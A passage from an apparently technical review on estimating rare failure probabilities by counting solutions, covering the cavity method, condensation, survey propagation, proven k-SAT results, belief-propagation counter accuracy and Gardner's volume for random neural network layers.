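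The largest clusters in a typical problem are at s = 0.16, where C(s) is zero. The correct exponent is therefore 0.160. With 1,000 variables, an error of 0.005 per variable multiplies the count by e⁵, or about 150. If the solutions were the inputs that make a network fail, the estimated failure probability would be about 150 times too high.

The same curve illustrates condensation. The most common clusters have s = 0.10. There are e²⁰ of them, or about 490 million, and together they hold e¹²⁰ solutions. A single cluster at s = 0.16 holds e¹⁶⁰, more than 10¹⁷ times as many. If BP settled on the fixed point of one of the most common clusters, it would estimate only e¹⁰⁰ solutions, so it can also greatly undercount the solutions to a particular problem.

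Suppose that adding constraints lowers the whole curve without changing its shape, and let h be its peak height, which was 0.02 in the example above. If h is more than 0.045, C(s) is still positive at s = 0.19, so the condition makes no difference and the plain exponent, 0.145 + h, is correct. This is the stage between clustering and condensation. Condensation happens at h = 0.045, and below that the correct exponent is 0.10 + √(0.18h). At h = 0 the last clusters disappear, but the plain exponent is still 0.145. If the curve is slightly lower still, the problem has no solutions, but the plain exponent gives an estimate of about e¹⁴⁵.

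Graph colouring has the same problem. The previous section's simple formula for the number of colourings, which BP reproduces, remains correct after clustering, but Krząkała and Zdeborová explain that from condensation onwards it is only an upper bound. For four colours and an average of 9.2 neighbours per point, the formula gives e^(0.063N), or about 10²⁷³ colourings for 10,000 points, even though a typical large graph with that many links has none.

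### Why BP stays right until condensation

BP can still work when the solutions split into clusters, even though the variables have different biases in each cluster. Its messages describe a solution drawn from all the clusters, so these biases can average out.

Suppose the solutions form two clusters of equal size. Two distant variables are each on with probability 0.9 in the first cluster and 0.1 in the second, independently within a cluster. Overall, each is on half the time. The probability that both are on is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, whereas multiplying their separate probabilities gives 0.25. Observing one variable shows which cluster the solution probably belongs to, which helps predict the other variable however far away it is.

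Suppose instead there are millions of equally large clusters, and in each one the two variables have independently chosen biases of 0.9 or 0.1. Both are then on with probability close to 0.25, so multiplying their individual probabilities gives nearly the right answer. The cavity argument needs only this approximate independence among the few variables around a removed constraint. It fails at condensation because a few clusters dominate, as in the two-cluster example.

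### Calculating the complexity

The complexity curve is not known in advance, so the one-step cavity method has to calculate it. Braunstein and Semerijan describe the method, which raises the number of solutions in each cluster to a power m before adding the clusters up. The logarithm of this sum, divided by N, is

φ(m) = the maximum of C(s) + m·s, over all s.

For m = 1 the sum counts solutions, and for m = 0 it counts clusters, whatever their size. Intermediate values of m select other points on the curve. For the made-up curve, φ(m) = 0.02 + 0.10m + 0.045m², and the complexity at the selected size is 0.02 − 0.045m². The complexity is negative at m = 1, which indicates that the exponent φ(1) = 0.165 is too high. It reaches zero at m = 2/3, where φ(m)/m gives the correct exponent, 0.160.

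To calculate φ(m) for a random family, the method replaces each BP message with a probability distribution over messages. The distribution describes how the message varies from cluster to cluster, with each cluster weighted by its number of solutions raised to the power m. Population dynamics can still solve the equations, but each member of the pool is now a distribution.

These calculations give the three thresholds. Clustering begins when the equations for m = 1 first have a solution other than the plain BP one. Condensation begins when the complexity for m = 1 falls below zero, and the satisfiability threshold is where the complexity for m = 0 reaches zero. Further steps of symmetry breaking require distributions over distributions of distributions, which Braunstein and Semerjian describe as extremely hard to handle numerically.

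### Survey propagation

Survey propagation is a form of BP that treats each cluster as a single configuration. It corresponds to m = 0, so it gives every cluster equal weight. Like BP, it can run on a single problem instance.

Its messages describe frozen variables. A variable is frozen in a cluster if it has the same value in every solution of that cluster. In k-SAT, a variable sends each of its clauses the probability that, in a randomly chosen cluster, it is frozen at the value that does not satisfy the clause. If all but one of a clause's variables are frozen that way, the remaining one must take the value that satisfies the clause.

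For example, take a variable that appears in three clauses of 3-SAT besides the one that is to receive its message. Two of the three need it to be on and one needs it to be off, and each clause forces it with probability 1/4. The chance that neither of the first two forces it on is (3/4)² = 9/16, and the chance that the third does not force it off is 3/4. The possibilities are:

- forced on only: 7/16 × 3/4 = 21/64
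- forced off only: 9/16 × 1/4 = 9/64
- not forced: 9/16 × 3/4 = 27/64
- forced both ways: 7/16 × 1/4 = 7/64.

The last case is a contradiction, so no cluster can contain it. Survey propagation discards it and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1. The variable is then frozen on in 37% of clusters, frozen off in 16% and free in 47%. The next message uses the 37% or the 16%, depending on which value fails to satisfy the receiving clause.

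Once the messages settle, a formula like Bethe's gives the logarithm of the number of clusters. For the made-up curve, this would be 0.02 per variable, or about 490 million clusters when N is 1,000. The formula would not give the number of solutions, which is e¹⁶⁰. Survey propagation can therefore indicate whether any solutions exist, but finding a failure probability requires counting them with the size-weighted calculation.

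Krząkała and Zdeborová point out that survey propagation also misses clusters in which every variable can take at least two values, because it detects only clusters with frozen variables. The early studies that relied on it located the colouring threshold correctly but gave an incomplete and partly inconsistent account of the clustered phase. Survey propagation has still been very successful at finding solutions. Schwardt and Budich note that it can solve random 3-SAT problems with more than 100,000 variables, even close to the satisfiability threshold.

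### What mathematicians have proved

Ding and colleagues describe the physicists' derivation of these stages as "highly non-rigorous", but mathematicians have since proved parts of it. In an early result, Mézard, Mora and Zecchina proved in *Clustering of solutions in the random satisfiability problem* that random k-SAT has a clustered phase for every k ≥ 8.

Ding and colleagues showed that the one-step theory gives the exact satisfiability threshold for all sufficiently large k. A standard way to prove that solutions exist is to show that the average of Z² is not much larger than the square of the average of Z. This fails for random k-SAT at any number of clauses per variable, because a few unusual formulas have so many solutions that they inflate the average of Z². Near the threshold, exceptionally large clusters of solutions inflate it further. Ding and colleagues therefore counted clusters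 instead of solutions, and held fixed the mix of local neighbourhoods in the formula.

A threshold theorem shows when solutions exist but doesn't count them. The strongest confirmation of the one-step count comes from regular NAE-SAT, in which every variable appears in the same number of clauses and each clause forbids its k entries from all being equal. Mathematicians first proved that the typical number of solutions has the exponent predicted by the one-step theory. *One-step replica symmetry breaking of random regular NAE-SAT I* (Nam, Sly and Sohn, 2020) then confirmed the predicted geometry by showing that, with a probability that does not shrink to zero as the problem grows, a bounded number of clusters contains most of the solutions. It also showed that the overlap between two random solutions concentrates at exactly two values.

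In XORSAT, where each constraint fixes whether an even or odd number of its variables are on, condensation coincides with the satisfiability threshold, according to *The satisfiability threshold and solution space of random uniquely extendable constraint satisfaction* (2025). The plain exponent is therefore right for XORSAT as long as solutions exist. *Exact reconstruction thresholds on hypertrees over a symmetric binary alphabet* (2026) proves where condensation happens in random NAE-SAT and in the two-colouring of random hypergraphs, under certain conditions.

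For k-SAT with small k, even the existence of a fixed satisfiability threshold was an open problem until 2026. Ehud Friedgut proved in 1999 that the change from solvable to unsolvable is sharp, but not that its position settles as N grows. *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT* (Carenini, August 2026) narrowed the range of clause numbers over which the change happens. Carenini's next paper narrowed the range enough to prove that the position settles for every k of at least 3. OpenAI's internal model then found another proof.

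Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, explains how OpenAI's proof works. Here a variable is frozen if it has the same value in every solution of the formula. A new clause can make a solvable formula unsolvable only if all k of its variables are frozen at values that violate the clause. The proof shows that the number of frozen variables, averaged over the process of adding clauses, is at most of order N^(1/k). As a result, the number of clauses at which a random formula loses its last solution varies little. For 3-SAT it varies by at most about N^(5/6), which is small compared with N.

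The proof then compares a formula on N variables with two smaller formulas that split those variables between them. The larger formula is at least as likely to be solvable as the two smaller ones are to both be solvable. Its threshold therefore cannot be much below the lower of their two thresholds, so the threshold converges as N grows.

Another result from 2026 concerns a softened version of the count, in which each violated clause multiplies an assignment's weight by e^(−β) instead of zero. Marc Mézard and Parisi had proposed a formula for the typical log Z per variable that allows any number of steps of symmetry breaking. Each choice of steps and distributions gives an upper bound, and the formula takes the lowest. Panchenko (2026), in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard–Parisi formula*, reports that the formula has now been proved for all k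 ≥ 2 and β > 0, and that one of the proofs came from OpenAI.

As β grows, the same formula gives the minimum number of violated clauses per variable. Panchenko proved that the satisfiability threshold is the largest number of clauses per variable for which this minimum is zero. Above the threshold, every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. Gamarnik had pointed out that earlier results did not rule out assignments that violate only a vanishing fraction.

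It is still unknown whether one step is enough for every k. Allowing only one step can raise the calculated threshold but never lower it, so the best one-step value is an upper bound on the true threshold. For 3-SAT, the existence of a threshold is proved, but the figure of 4.267 is still a prediction.

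## How accurate are the counts?

Most theorems about these methods prove that the error in log Z divided by N, the number of variables, shrinks to zero as N grows. But a small error per variable can still be a large error in the count, as the made-up complexity curve showed. With 1,000 variables, an error of 0.01 per variable makes the count, and so the failure probability, wrong by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. To get the count right to within a factor of two, we would need to know log Z per variable to within 0.0007.

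How much an error in the count matters depends on how small the failure probability p is. Suppose a network has 1,000 input bits and gets a million queries a day. If p is 10⁻⁹, an error of 0.01 per variable could put the estimate anywhere from 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, or from one failure in 60,000 years to 22 a day. If p is 10⁻⁴⁰, the same error still leaves the estimate below 10⁻³⁵, so we could safely conclude that nobody will ever see the failure.

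### What mathematicians have proved about BP

The most complete result is for random 2-SAT, in which each clause rules out one of the four settings of two variables. A computer can quickly find a solution to a 2-SAT formula if there is one, but counting the solutions exactly is #P-hard. Large random formulas almost always have solutions if each variable appears in fewer than two clauses on average, and almost never do if the average is above two.

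*The number of satisfying assignments of random 2-SAT formulas* (Achlioptas, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues, 2021) proves that BP gives the correct log Z per variable throughout the range where solutions exist. When variables appear in 1.2 clauses on average, the value is 0.515. The best lower bound proved before was 0.072. The average number of solutions gives 0.521, which with 1,000 variables already makes the count too high by a factor of one or two hundred.

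The proof shows that a variable's probability of being on hardly depends on the values of distant variables, even for the values that would influence it most. Long loops therefore cause little error. But the theorem only guarantees that the error in log Z is small compared with N, so at N = 10,000 it could be 50 or 100.

*The number of random 2-SAT solutions is asymptotically log-normal* (Chatterjee, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues, 2024) shows that log Z follows a bell curve across random formulas. Its standard deviation grows like √N, where N is the number of variables, with a constant that depends on the density of clauses. If the standard deviation were 0.1√N, it would be 10 for 10,000 variables, and a formula one standard deviation above the median would have about 22,000 times as many solutions as the median formula. Even an exact theory of the whole family cannot predict log Z for a particular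 formula more accurately than this spread allows. Running BP on the formula itself might do better, but nobody has proved that it does.

The count varies much less in some other problems. Chatterjee and colleagues note that in graph colouring, NAE-SAT and XORSAT, the fluctuations of log Z stay bounded as N grows, for most of the range where solutions exist. For each of these problems, one formula then gives the count for nearly every instance to within a bounded factor. These problems have a symmetry that 2-SAT lacks. In graph colouring, for example, swapping two colours turns any valid colouring into another one.

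*Belief Propagation on the random k-SAT model* (Coja-Oghlan, Müller and Ravelomanana, 2020) proves that if the problem is replica symmetric, BP gives the right log Z per variable for large k, any β of at least 1, and up to 2^k ln 2 − 10k clauses per variable. Here Z is the previous section's softened count, with its penalty of e^(−β) per violated clause. The last solutions disappear at about 2^k ln 2 − 0.85 clauses per variable, so the theorem covers almost the whole range in which solutions exist.

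Physicists expect replica symmetry, which here means that two randomly chosen variables are nearly independent, to hold throughout the range. When the BP theorem appeared, mathematicians had proved this only for formulas with far fewer clauses. Chen, Lonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Counting random k-SAT near the satisfiability threshold*, have since proved it for exact solutions up to 2^k/k^c clauses per variable, where c is a constant. The BP theorem is about the softened count, so the two results do not combine directly.

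Coja-Oghlan and colleagues also proved that, for large k and β, BP overestimates log Z per variable just below the satisfiability threshold, and that the error does not shrink as N grows. This happens in the last 0.19 clauses per variable before the solutions disappear, where physicists had predicted condensation.

### Errors on individual formulas

We can measure BP's accuracy on a particular formula with a few hundred variables by comparing its estimate with an exact count. We can't infer that accuracy from theorems about large random formulas.

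In *Leveraging Belief Propagation, Backtrack Search, and Statistics for Model Counting*, Kroc, Sabharwal and Selman (2007) ran belief propagation (BP) once and took the Bethe estimate as the count. This estimate was fairly accurate on random formulas but often highly inaccurate on structured ones. Standard BP did not converge on most formulas of interest, so they used a damped version.

They then built a counter, BPCount, that uses BP in a way that tolerates its mistakes:

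1. Run BP to estimate how often each variable is on among the solutions, and pick the variable closest to half.
2. Set that variable on with BP's estimated probability q, and off otherwise.
3. Divide the eventual count by q if the variable went on, or by 1 − q if it went off.
4. Simplify the formula and repeat until an exact counter can finish the job.

The average result of this procedure is the exact count, whatever values of q it uses. Suppose 30 of 100 solutions have the variable on. With q = 0.3, both outcomes give 100. With q = 0.5, the result is 60 or 140, which still averages 100. Poor estimates from BP therefore make the results vary more but don't bias them. BPCount repeats the procedure several times, takes the lowest result and reduces it further to get a lower bound that holds with 99% confidence.

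The table compares some of these bounds with the true counts. A Latin square is a grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. Langford's problem is to arrange two copies of each number from 1 to n so that exactly k other numbers lie between the two copies of each number k.

| Formula | Variables | True count | BPCount's lower bound | Too low by a factor of | Error in log Z per variable |
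|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit synthesis | 252 | 2.1 × 10²⁹ | 2.8 × 10²⁸ | 7.5 | 0.008 |
| Random 3-SAT, 3.5 clauses per variable | 150 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 875 | 0.045 |
| Latin square, size 11 | 910 | 5.4 × 10³³ | 6.4 × 10³⁰ | 840 | 0.007 |
| Langford, n = 12 | 576 | 1.0 × 10⁵ | 2.3 × 10³ | 43 | 0.007 |
| Langford, n = 23 | 2,116 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁵ | 25 billion | 0.011 |

The error per variable can be misleading. For the larger Langford formula, it is only a quarter of the error for the random 3-SAT formula, but the bound is too low by a factor of 25 billion. These bounds are low by design, so a best guess would be closer to the true count. The bounds were also quick to compute. BPCount took about a minute on the Latin square, while the best exact counter had found fewer than 10⁸ of the solutions after 12 hours.

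It is unclear how much of this success is due to BP, because BPCount also uses a SAT solver (a program that searches for solutions) to check whether both values of a variable are possible before setting it. Kroc and colleagues found that with these checks, some bounds were surprisingly good even when random numbers replaced BP's estimates. BP's estimates still improved the bounds significantly.

Later researchers trained neural networks to improve BP's messages. In *Belief Propagation Neural Networks* (2020), Kuck, Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the usual damping with a learned correction. They tested it on 50 small magnets, each a 10 × 10 grid of spins whose neighbours favour equal values. Standard BP failed to converge on six of them. On the other 44, its typical (root-mean-square) error in log Z was 7.20, a factor of about 1,300 in Z. The trained version's error was 0.97, a factor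 of 2.6.

A version of the network trained to count solutions of logical formulas had an error of 0.30 in log Z, the natural log of the count, on one category of benchmark. That is an error of about 35% in the count. For a single network trained on all the categories together, the error in log Z rose to 5.31, or a factor of about 200 in the count. So the accuracy depends a good deal on having similar formulas to train on.

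*NSNet* (2022) describes another trained variant and compares it with ApproxMC3, a counter that bounds its relative error with high probability. ApproxMC3 adds random parity constraints, each of which removes about half the solutions, until a SAT solver can list the rest. It then doubles the number of listed solutions once for each constraint added.

| Test formulas | NSNet's error in log Z | ApproxMC3's error in log Z | NSNet's time per formula | ApproxMC3's time per formula |
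|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD (circuits, networks and programs) | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.02 s | 123 s |
| SATLIB (random 3-SAT and colouring, 100–600 variables) | 1.71 | 0.05 | under 0.01 s | 13 s |

NSNet's typical error is a factor of 2.6 on the first set and 5.5 on the second, while ApproxMC3's error is 3% to 5%. But ApproxMC3 failed to finish 33 of the 257 BIRD formulas within 5,000 seconds. Plain BP did so badly on both sets that the paper leaves it out of the main comparison. In *Attn-JGNN*, Zhang and Lai (2025) train a network on the cluster messages mentioned earlier and report a 31% improvement in accuracy over NSNet.

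For a rare failure, an error of a factor of three or five would usually be good enough. But the trained variants come with no guarantee, and these tests include only formulas that an exact counter could solve within 5,000 seconds. Kuck and colleagues also trained on the formulas that the exact counter solved fastest and tested on the slowest. In three of seven categories, the error stayed within 33% of its value under a random split. This is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't establish how accurate the counts are for formulas that no exact counter can handle.

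Counters with guarantees also work on small binarized networks. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) compares several on 960 counting problems. The exact counter Ganak solved 424 and standard ApproxMC solved 770. A version of ApproxMC that handles the neurons' constraints directly solved 868.

### Algorithms with a guaranteed relative error

For random k-SAT, some algorithms provably estimate Z to within a chosen percentage in polynomial time. This is much harder than estimating log Z per variable accurately. We can build a count one clause at a time, as in the cavity argument, by multiplying together the fraction of current solutions that satisfy each new clause. With 4,000 clauses, keeping the total error within 10% requires each fraction to be accurate to within about 0.0025% if the errors all go the same way.

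*Counting good truth assignments of random k-SAT formulae* (Montanari and Shah) used belief propagation to approximate the logarithm of the number of assignments that violate only a small fraction of clauses. Its guarantee holds only up to about 2 ln k / k clauses per variable. For k = 10 that is less than half a clause per variable, whereas solutions exist up to about 709. *Counting solutions to random CNF formulas* (Galanis, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm for Z itself at densities that grow exponentially with k. Its limit of 2^(k/300)/k³ clauses per variable exceeds one only when k is above about 12,000. By 2023, other researchers could draw nearly uniform random solutions up to about 2^(k/3) clauses per variable.

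Chen and colleagues then reached 2^k/k^c for both counting and drawing random solutions. They showed how to pair the solutions of a formula with the solutions of the same formula minus one clause, so that paired solutions differ in only about log N variables on average. The effect of a clause therefore stays local, which is close to what the cavity method assumes. The drawback is that the running time is a power of N whose exponent grows with k and with the density of clauses.

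*Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (He, Li and Yang, 2026) reduced the time needed to draw random solutions to little more than N², at densities up to 2^k/k¹⁶. ChatGPT suggested the main approach to the proof. The theorem requires k to be at least 2²⁰, so every clause has more than a million variables. The researchers did not try to lower this threshold, but for now the result is only of theoretical interest.

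All of these algorithms depend on the formula being random. Under standard assumptions, approximate counting for arbitrary formulas becomes hard once variables appear in about 2^(k/2) clauses. Chen and colleagues reached densities at which variables in a random formula appear in far more clauses than that.

### Why finding a solution gets hard

Solutions to random k-SAT exist up to about 2^k ln 2 clauses per variable, but Fix, the best algorithm proven to find them quickly, reaches only about 2^k ln k / k. The solutions also break up into clusters at roughly this density. Bresler and Huang (2021), in *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials*, proved that a large class of algorithms fails above about 4.911 times Fix's limit.

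An algorithm in this class computes each variable's value from a polynomial of limited degree in the entries that describe the formula. The class includes Fix, as well as BP and survey propagation when they run for a limited number of rounds and then fix variables one by one. Bresler and Huang even allow an assistant with unlimited computing power to correct a small fraction of the variables.

The proof uses the overlap gap property, which in its simplest form means that any two solutions are either very similar or very different. Suppose an algorithm is stable, so that changing one clause changes its output only a little. We start with a random formula and replace its clauses one at a time until the formula is completely new. The algorithm's solution to the last formula will have little in common with its solution to the first. Since the output changed in small steps, it must at some point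 have been moderately similar to the first solution. If the gap also holds between solutions of these related formulas, the algorithm must have failed to solve at least one of them. For k-SAT, this argument with two solutions isn't strong enough, and Bresler and Huang had to rule out a more complicated arrangement of many solutions.

The theorem excludes only polynomials whose failure probability is below some inverse power of N, and it applies only when k is large. For k = 10, its formula gives a barrier of about 1,160 clauses per variable, which is above the satisfiability threshold of 709, so it would exclude nothing. Survey propagation solves very large 3-SAT formulas close to the threshold. An overlap gap also doesn't stop every fast algorithm. The solutions of XORSAT form distant clusters too, but a computer can easily find a solution by treating the constraints as linear equations.

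### Can a count be right where nobody can find a solution?

If we can know the number of solutions without finding any, testers might be able to estimate a failure rate without producing a failing input. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that each output bit behaves like a coin flip. About one input in 2⁸⁰ should therefore give an output that starts with 80 zeros. We can estimate this fraction without finding such an input, which would take about 2⁸⁰ attempts.

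There is good theoretical evidence that belief propagation (BP) can give accurate counts in random constraint problems even when solutions are hard to find. For k = 30, the leading terms of the formulas put the limit of the Fix algorithm at 0.11 × 2³⁰ clauses per variable, the barrier for low-degree polynomials at 0.56 × 2³⁰ and the satisfiability threshold at 0.69 × 2³⁰. The BP theorem of Coja-Oghlan and colleagues extends to within 300 clauses per variable of the threshold. If replica symmetry holds, as physicists expect, BP gives the right log Z per variable for the softened count at densities where no fast algorithm is known to find a solution.

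BP can do this because counting solutions takes much less information than finding one. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues showed that under the same assumption, most variables are on with probability close to 1/2. These probabilities are almost no help in finding any particular solution, but they are enough to work out what fraction of assignments survives each new clause. Counting also doesn't require choosing one cluster of solutions over the others, which a stable search algorithm has trouble doing.

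Other results are unconditional. *The number of satisfying assignments of random regular k-SAT formulas* (Coja-Oghlan and Wormald, 2016) studies formulas in which every variable appears equally often with and without a negation. For large k, it determines the limiting distribution of log Z just below the satisfiability threshold, where no fast search method is known. For NAE-SAT, Chatterjee and colleagues describe bounded fluctuations, which mean that a mathematical formula gives the count to within a bounded factor for most of the satisfiable range. Part of that range lies above 2^(k−1) ln² k / k clauses per variable, where David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan proved that a class of message-passing algorithms fails to find solutions, as Bresler and Huang recount.

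However, the algorithms with the strongest guarantees for a particular k-SAT formula, which bound the relative error, all stop below Fix's limit, where a fast algorithm can also find a solution. Beyond that limit, BP's guarantee covers only log Z per variable, which allows large errors in Z. The more precise results there are predictions for a random family of formulas.

An estimator that was accurate on every problem could also be used to find failures. Suppose its estimates were always within a factor of two of the true count, and zero whenever there were no failures. A tester could fix the first input bit to 0 and then to 1, estimate the number of failures in each case, and keep the value with the larger estimate. Repeating this for each remaining bit would produce a failing input for a 1,000-bit network after at most 2,000 estimates. So if failing inputs are hard to find, every fast estimator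 must be badly wrong on some of the problems with bits fixed in this way.

Chen and colleagues proved that, for large k, fixing the variables of a random k-SAT formula one at a time according to BP's estimates fails beyond roughly Fix's limit. BP's count for the original formula may still be correct, but fixing some of the variables produces a formula that is no longer random in the same way. A tester who narrows the input distribution to a particular kind of prompt may have the same problem, because an estimator that was accurate over the full distribution could be wrong for that subset.

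The counters that are accurate on real formulas still rely on finding solutions. ApproxMC uses a SAT solver to list some solutions, and BPCount uses a SAT solver to avoid dead ends. The BP variants that don't search for solutions are much faster but less accurate, and researchers have checked them only on formulas that another program could count.

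## What do rare outputs look like in a random network?

The accuracy results so far are mostly about logical formulas. The closest equivalent for neural networks is a network with random weights. It does nothing useful, but theorists can calculate how often its rare outputs occur, sometimes exactly.

### One layer of neurons

Suppose a layer has n inputs and k neurons. Each neuron has n random weights and switches on if the weighted sum of its inputs is zero or more. The weights and inputs all come from bell curves centred on zero. The rare output occurs when all k neurons are on at once, much like the earlier example in which a catastrophe needs twenty active features.

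Each neuron cuts the input space in two along a flat boundary through the origin and is on in one of the halves, called a half-space. All k neurons are on where their half-spaces overlap, so the failure probability is the share of input directions that lie in this overlap.

For any fixed input, each neuron is on with probability 1/2 over the random weights, independently of the others. The average failure probability for k neurons is therefore exactly 2⁻ᵏ, which is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for 100 neurons.

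A particular network's failure probability can be quite different from the average over random networks. One example is a layer with two inputs and three neurons, where failure means that all three neurons are on. The neurons' boundaries are three lines through the origin, which cut the plane into six sectors, each with a different on/off pattern. There are eight possible patterns, so two never occur. The all-on pattern is as likely as any other to be missing, so a quarter of random networks have a failure probability of zero. The rest average 1/6, so the overall average is 1/8, as expected.

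### How far one network is from the average

With more inputs, the difference comes mainly from small correlations between the neurons' weights. Let r be the cosine of the angle between the weights of two neurons. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, show that two such neurons disagree on a fraction arccos(r)/π of random inputs. When they agree, they are equally likely to be both on or both off, so

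Pr[both on] = 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π).

The probability is 1/4 when the weights are uncorrelated and 1/3 when r is 0.5. For small r, the correlation multiplies the probability by about 1 + 2r/π. With 1,000 inputs, r is typically about ±0.03, so a single pair changes the probability by only 2%. But 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs, and their effects add up.

If k is much smaller than n, the effects of the pairs nearly multiply, so their logarithms add. Each pair contributes a variance of about 4/(π²n) to the log of the failure probability, and there are about k²/2 pairs. The log is therefore roughly normal, with variance

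2k²/(π²n).

If the log of a quantity is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the quantity's average is exp(μ + σ²/2). Here the average must be exactly 2⁻ᵏ, so μ is lower than −k ln 2 by σ²/2, which is k²/(π²n).

For n = 1,000 and k = 100, the variance is about 2.03, so the typical failure probability is e^(−1.01) × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 0.36 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰. One standard deviation multiplies or divides this by about four, so about two thirds of networks have a failure probability between 0.09 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1.5 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With only 10 neurons, the typical value is 0.99 times the average and the spread is about 15%.

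For a network whose weights we know, we don't have to accept a fourfold uncertainty. If we scale each neuron's weights to length 1 and add them up as vectors, the sum of all the pair correlations is (L² − k)/2, where L is the length of the total. The estimate for this particular network is then

log p ≈ −k ln 2 + (L² − k)/π − k²/(π²n).

If L² is 104.5 instead of 100, for example, the failure probability is about four times the typical value. This formula omits some terms, which causes an error of roughly 30% for 100 neurons and 1,000 inputs. A later section covers a more accurate algorithm for such half-spaces from ARC (the Alignment Research Center).

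### Gardner's volume

When k is comparable to n, the pair formula is no longer enough. Elizabeth Gardner solved this case in the late 1980s while studying a different question. She asked what share of all possible weights would make a perceptron, a single artificial neuron, give the right yes/no answers on a set of random examples. A neuron's weighted sum stays the same if we swap its weights and inputs, so her examples correspond to our neurons' weights and her unknown weights correspond to our input. The share she calculated, now called the Gardner volume, is therefore our failure probability.

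Her calculation used the replica method. With α = k/n, it gives the typical log p divided by n as the minimum, over q between 0 and 1, of

α · E[ln H(u√(q/(1−q)))] + q/(2(1−q)) + ½ ln(1−q).

Here H(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x, and E averages over a standard normal variable u. The value of q at the minimum is the typical cosine between two random inputs that each switch on every neuron.

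For 100 neurons and 1,000 inputs, the formula gives a typical value of 0.35 times 2⁻¹⁰⁰, close to the simpler estimate. For 500 neurons, the typical value is about 30 trillion times lower than the average.

The value of q measures how much the failing inputs have in common. It is only 0.06 with 100 neurons, so two failing inputs are almost as different as two random ones. Each neuron's condition pushes the input slightly towards that neuron's weights, and all the failing inputs share this push. With 500 neurons, q rises to 0.31.

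At α = 2, the typical volume drops to zero. A layer with 1,000 inputs and noticeably more than 2,000 random neurons will almost certainly have no input vector that switches them all on. The average volume is still 2⁻ᵏ, because a few exceptional networks have such vectors.

The limit is lower if each neuron's weighted sum must exceed a positive threshold, called a margin. Shcherbina and Tirozzi's *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem* gives a formula for this limit when the input has a fixed length of √n, which makes each weighted sum about 1 in size. With a margin of 1, the limit falls from two neurons per input to about 0.52.

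### When the formula is exact

Gardner's calculation assumed replica symmetry, but Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved that her formula is right for every α below the limit and every margin of zero or more. They describe this as one of the first spin-glass problems that mathematicians could solve for all values of its parameters. Stojnic (2013) later proved many of the same results more simply in *Another look at the Gardner problem*.

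The formula is exact because the set of failing inputs is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two failing inputs (or the shorter arc, on a sphere) contains only failing inputs. Each half-space is convex, and so is the overlap of any number of them. The failing inputs therefore cannot split into separate clusters.

The proof uses a nineteenth-century theorem about how the volume of a convex set changes from one parallel slice to the next. Shcherbina and Tirozzi use this theorem to show that correlations between the coordinates of a random solution are weak, with an average squared value of at most a constant divided by n. The cavity argument normally has to assume weak correlations, but here they follow from convexity. With a negative margin, each neuron allows more than half of the sphere, so the set of solutions isn't convex and the proof doesn't apply.

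The proof also has to handle networks with no failing inputs. The log of zero is minus infinity, so even one such network in a billion would make the mean log minus infinity. Shcherbina and Tirozzi therefore replace any volume below e^(−Mn) with e^(−Mn), where M is a large constant. A "typical" failure probability calculated this way can miss a small fraction of networks that never fail.

Like most of the theorems about logical formulas, this one covers only the log of the volume divided by n, so the estimated failure probability could still be off by a large factor.

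### Inputs of plus or minus 1

Suppose each input is either +1 or −1. The average failure probability is still 2⁻ᵏ, since the argument for it works for any fixed input. If k is much smaller than n, the formula for the spread also hardly changes, because a weighted sum of many ±1 inputs is nearly normal.

A network with n binary inputs and k neurons has 2ⁿ possible input vectors, of which 2^(n−k) fail on average. With 1,000 inputs and 1,010 neurons, this average is 1/1,024, so at most one network in 1,024 has a failing input vector. If the inputs were real-valued, failures would typically persist until the network had almost 2,000 neurons.

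The set of failing inputs is also no longer convex. The ±1 inputs are the corners of a cube, and the failing ones are those that lie in the overlap of the half-spaces. Lucibello and Malatesta point out that moving from one solution to another by flipping one variable at a time may require passing through corners that are not solutions.

*From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) describes typical solutions in neural networks as isolated and far apart, like the holes on a golf course. Physicists usually mean this for variables that are ±1. Two typical solutions differ in a fixed fraction of their variables, however large the network is.

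This makes a typical solution very hard to find, but the number of solutions can still be estimated accurately. Plain belief propagation stays accurate until condensation. If every solution is its own cluster, condensation need not happen while exponentially many solutions remain.

The same review discusses rare regions where solutions are packed closely together, and describes them as important for understanding algorithms. If a search for failing inputs mostly ends in such regions, the failures it finds may look quite unlike typical ones.

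The replica-symmetric approach also works for other kinds of layer. *Sparse Representations, Inference and Learning* (Lauditi, Troiani and Mézard, 2023) describes a general model in which the inputs are independent, with any distribution, and each neuron multiplies the statistical weight of an input by some function of the neuron's weighted sum. In the half-space problem, this function is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 otherwise. Other functions could require the sum to lie in a certain range, or merely make some sums less likely. The approach relies on each network weight having only a small influence, of order 1/√n.

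### The output of a deep network as an energy

In a deep network, each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its input, so the failing inputs no longer form a simple intersection of half-spaces. We can still define a failure as an output below some limit, so the failing inputs are those where a random function takes low values. In *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning*, Montanari (2026) describes spin glass theory as the study of such sets and of the function's lowest points.

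Winer and Hanin (2025), in *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians*, apply this theory to fully connected networks with random weights. They treat the output H(x) as the energy of the input x and ask which inputs give very negative outputs. Most earlier work in this area instead fixes the inputs and studies how the output varies over random weights, or treats the weights as the variables and the training loss as the energy.

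All the layers have widths proportional to a large number N. On a typical random input, the output is around √N in size, but the lowest outputs are of order −N. For N = 1,000, a typical output is about 30 in size, while the lowest outputs are hundreds or more below zero.

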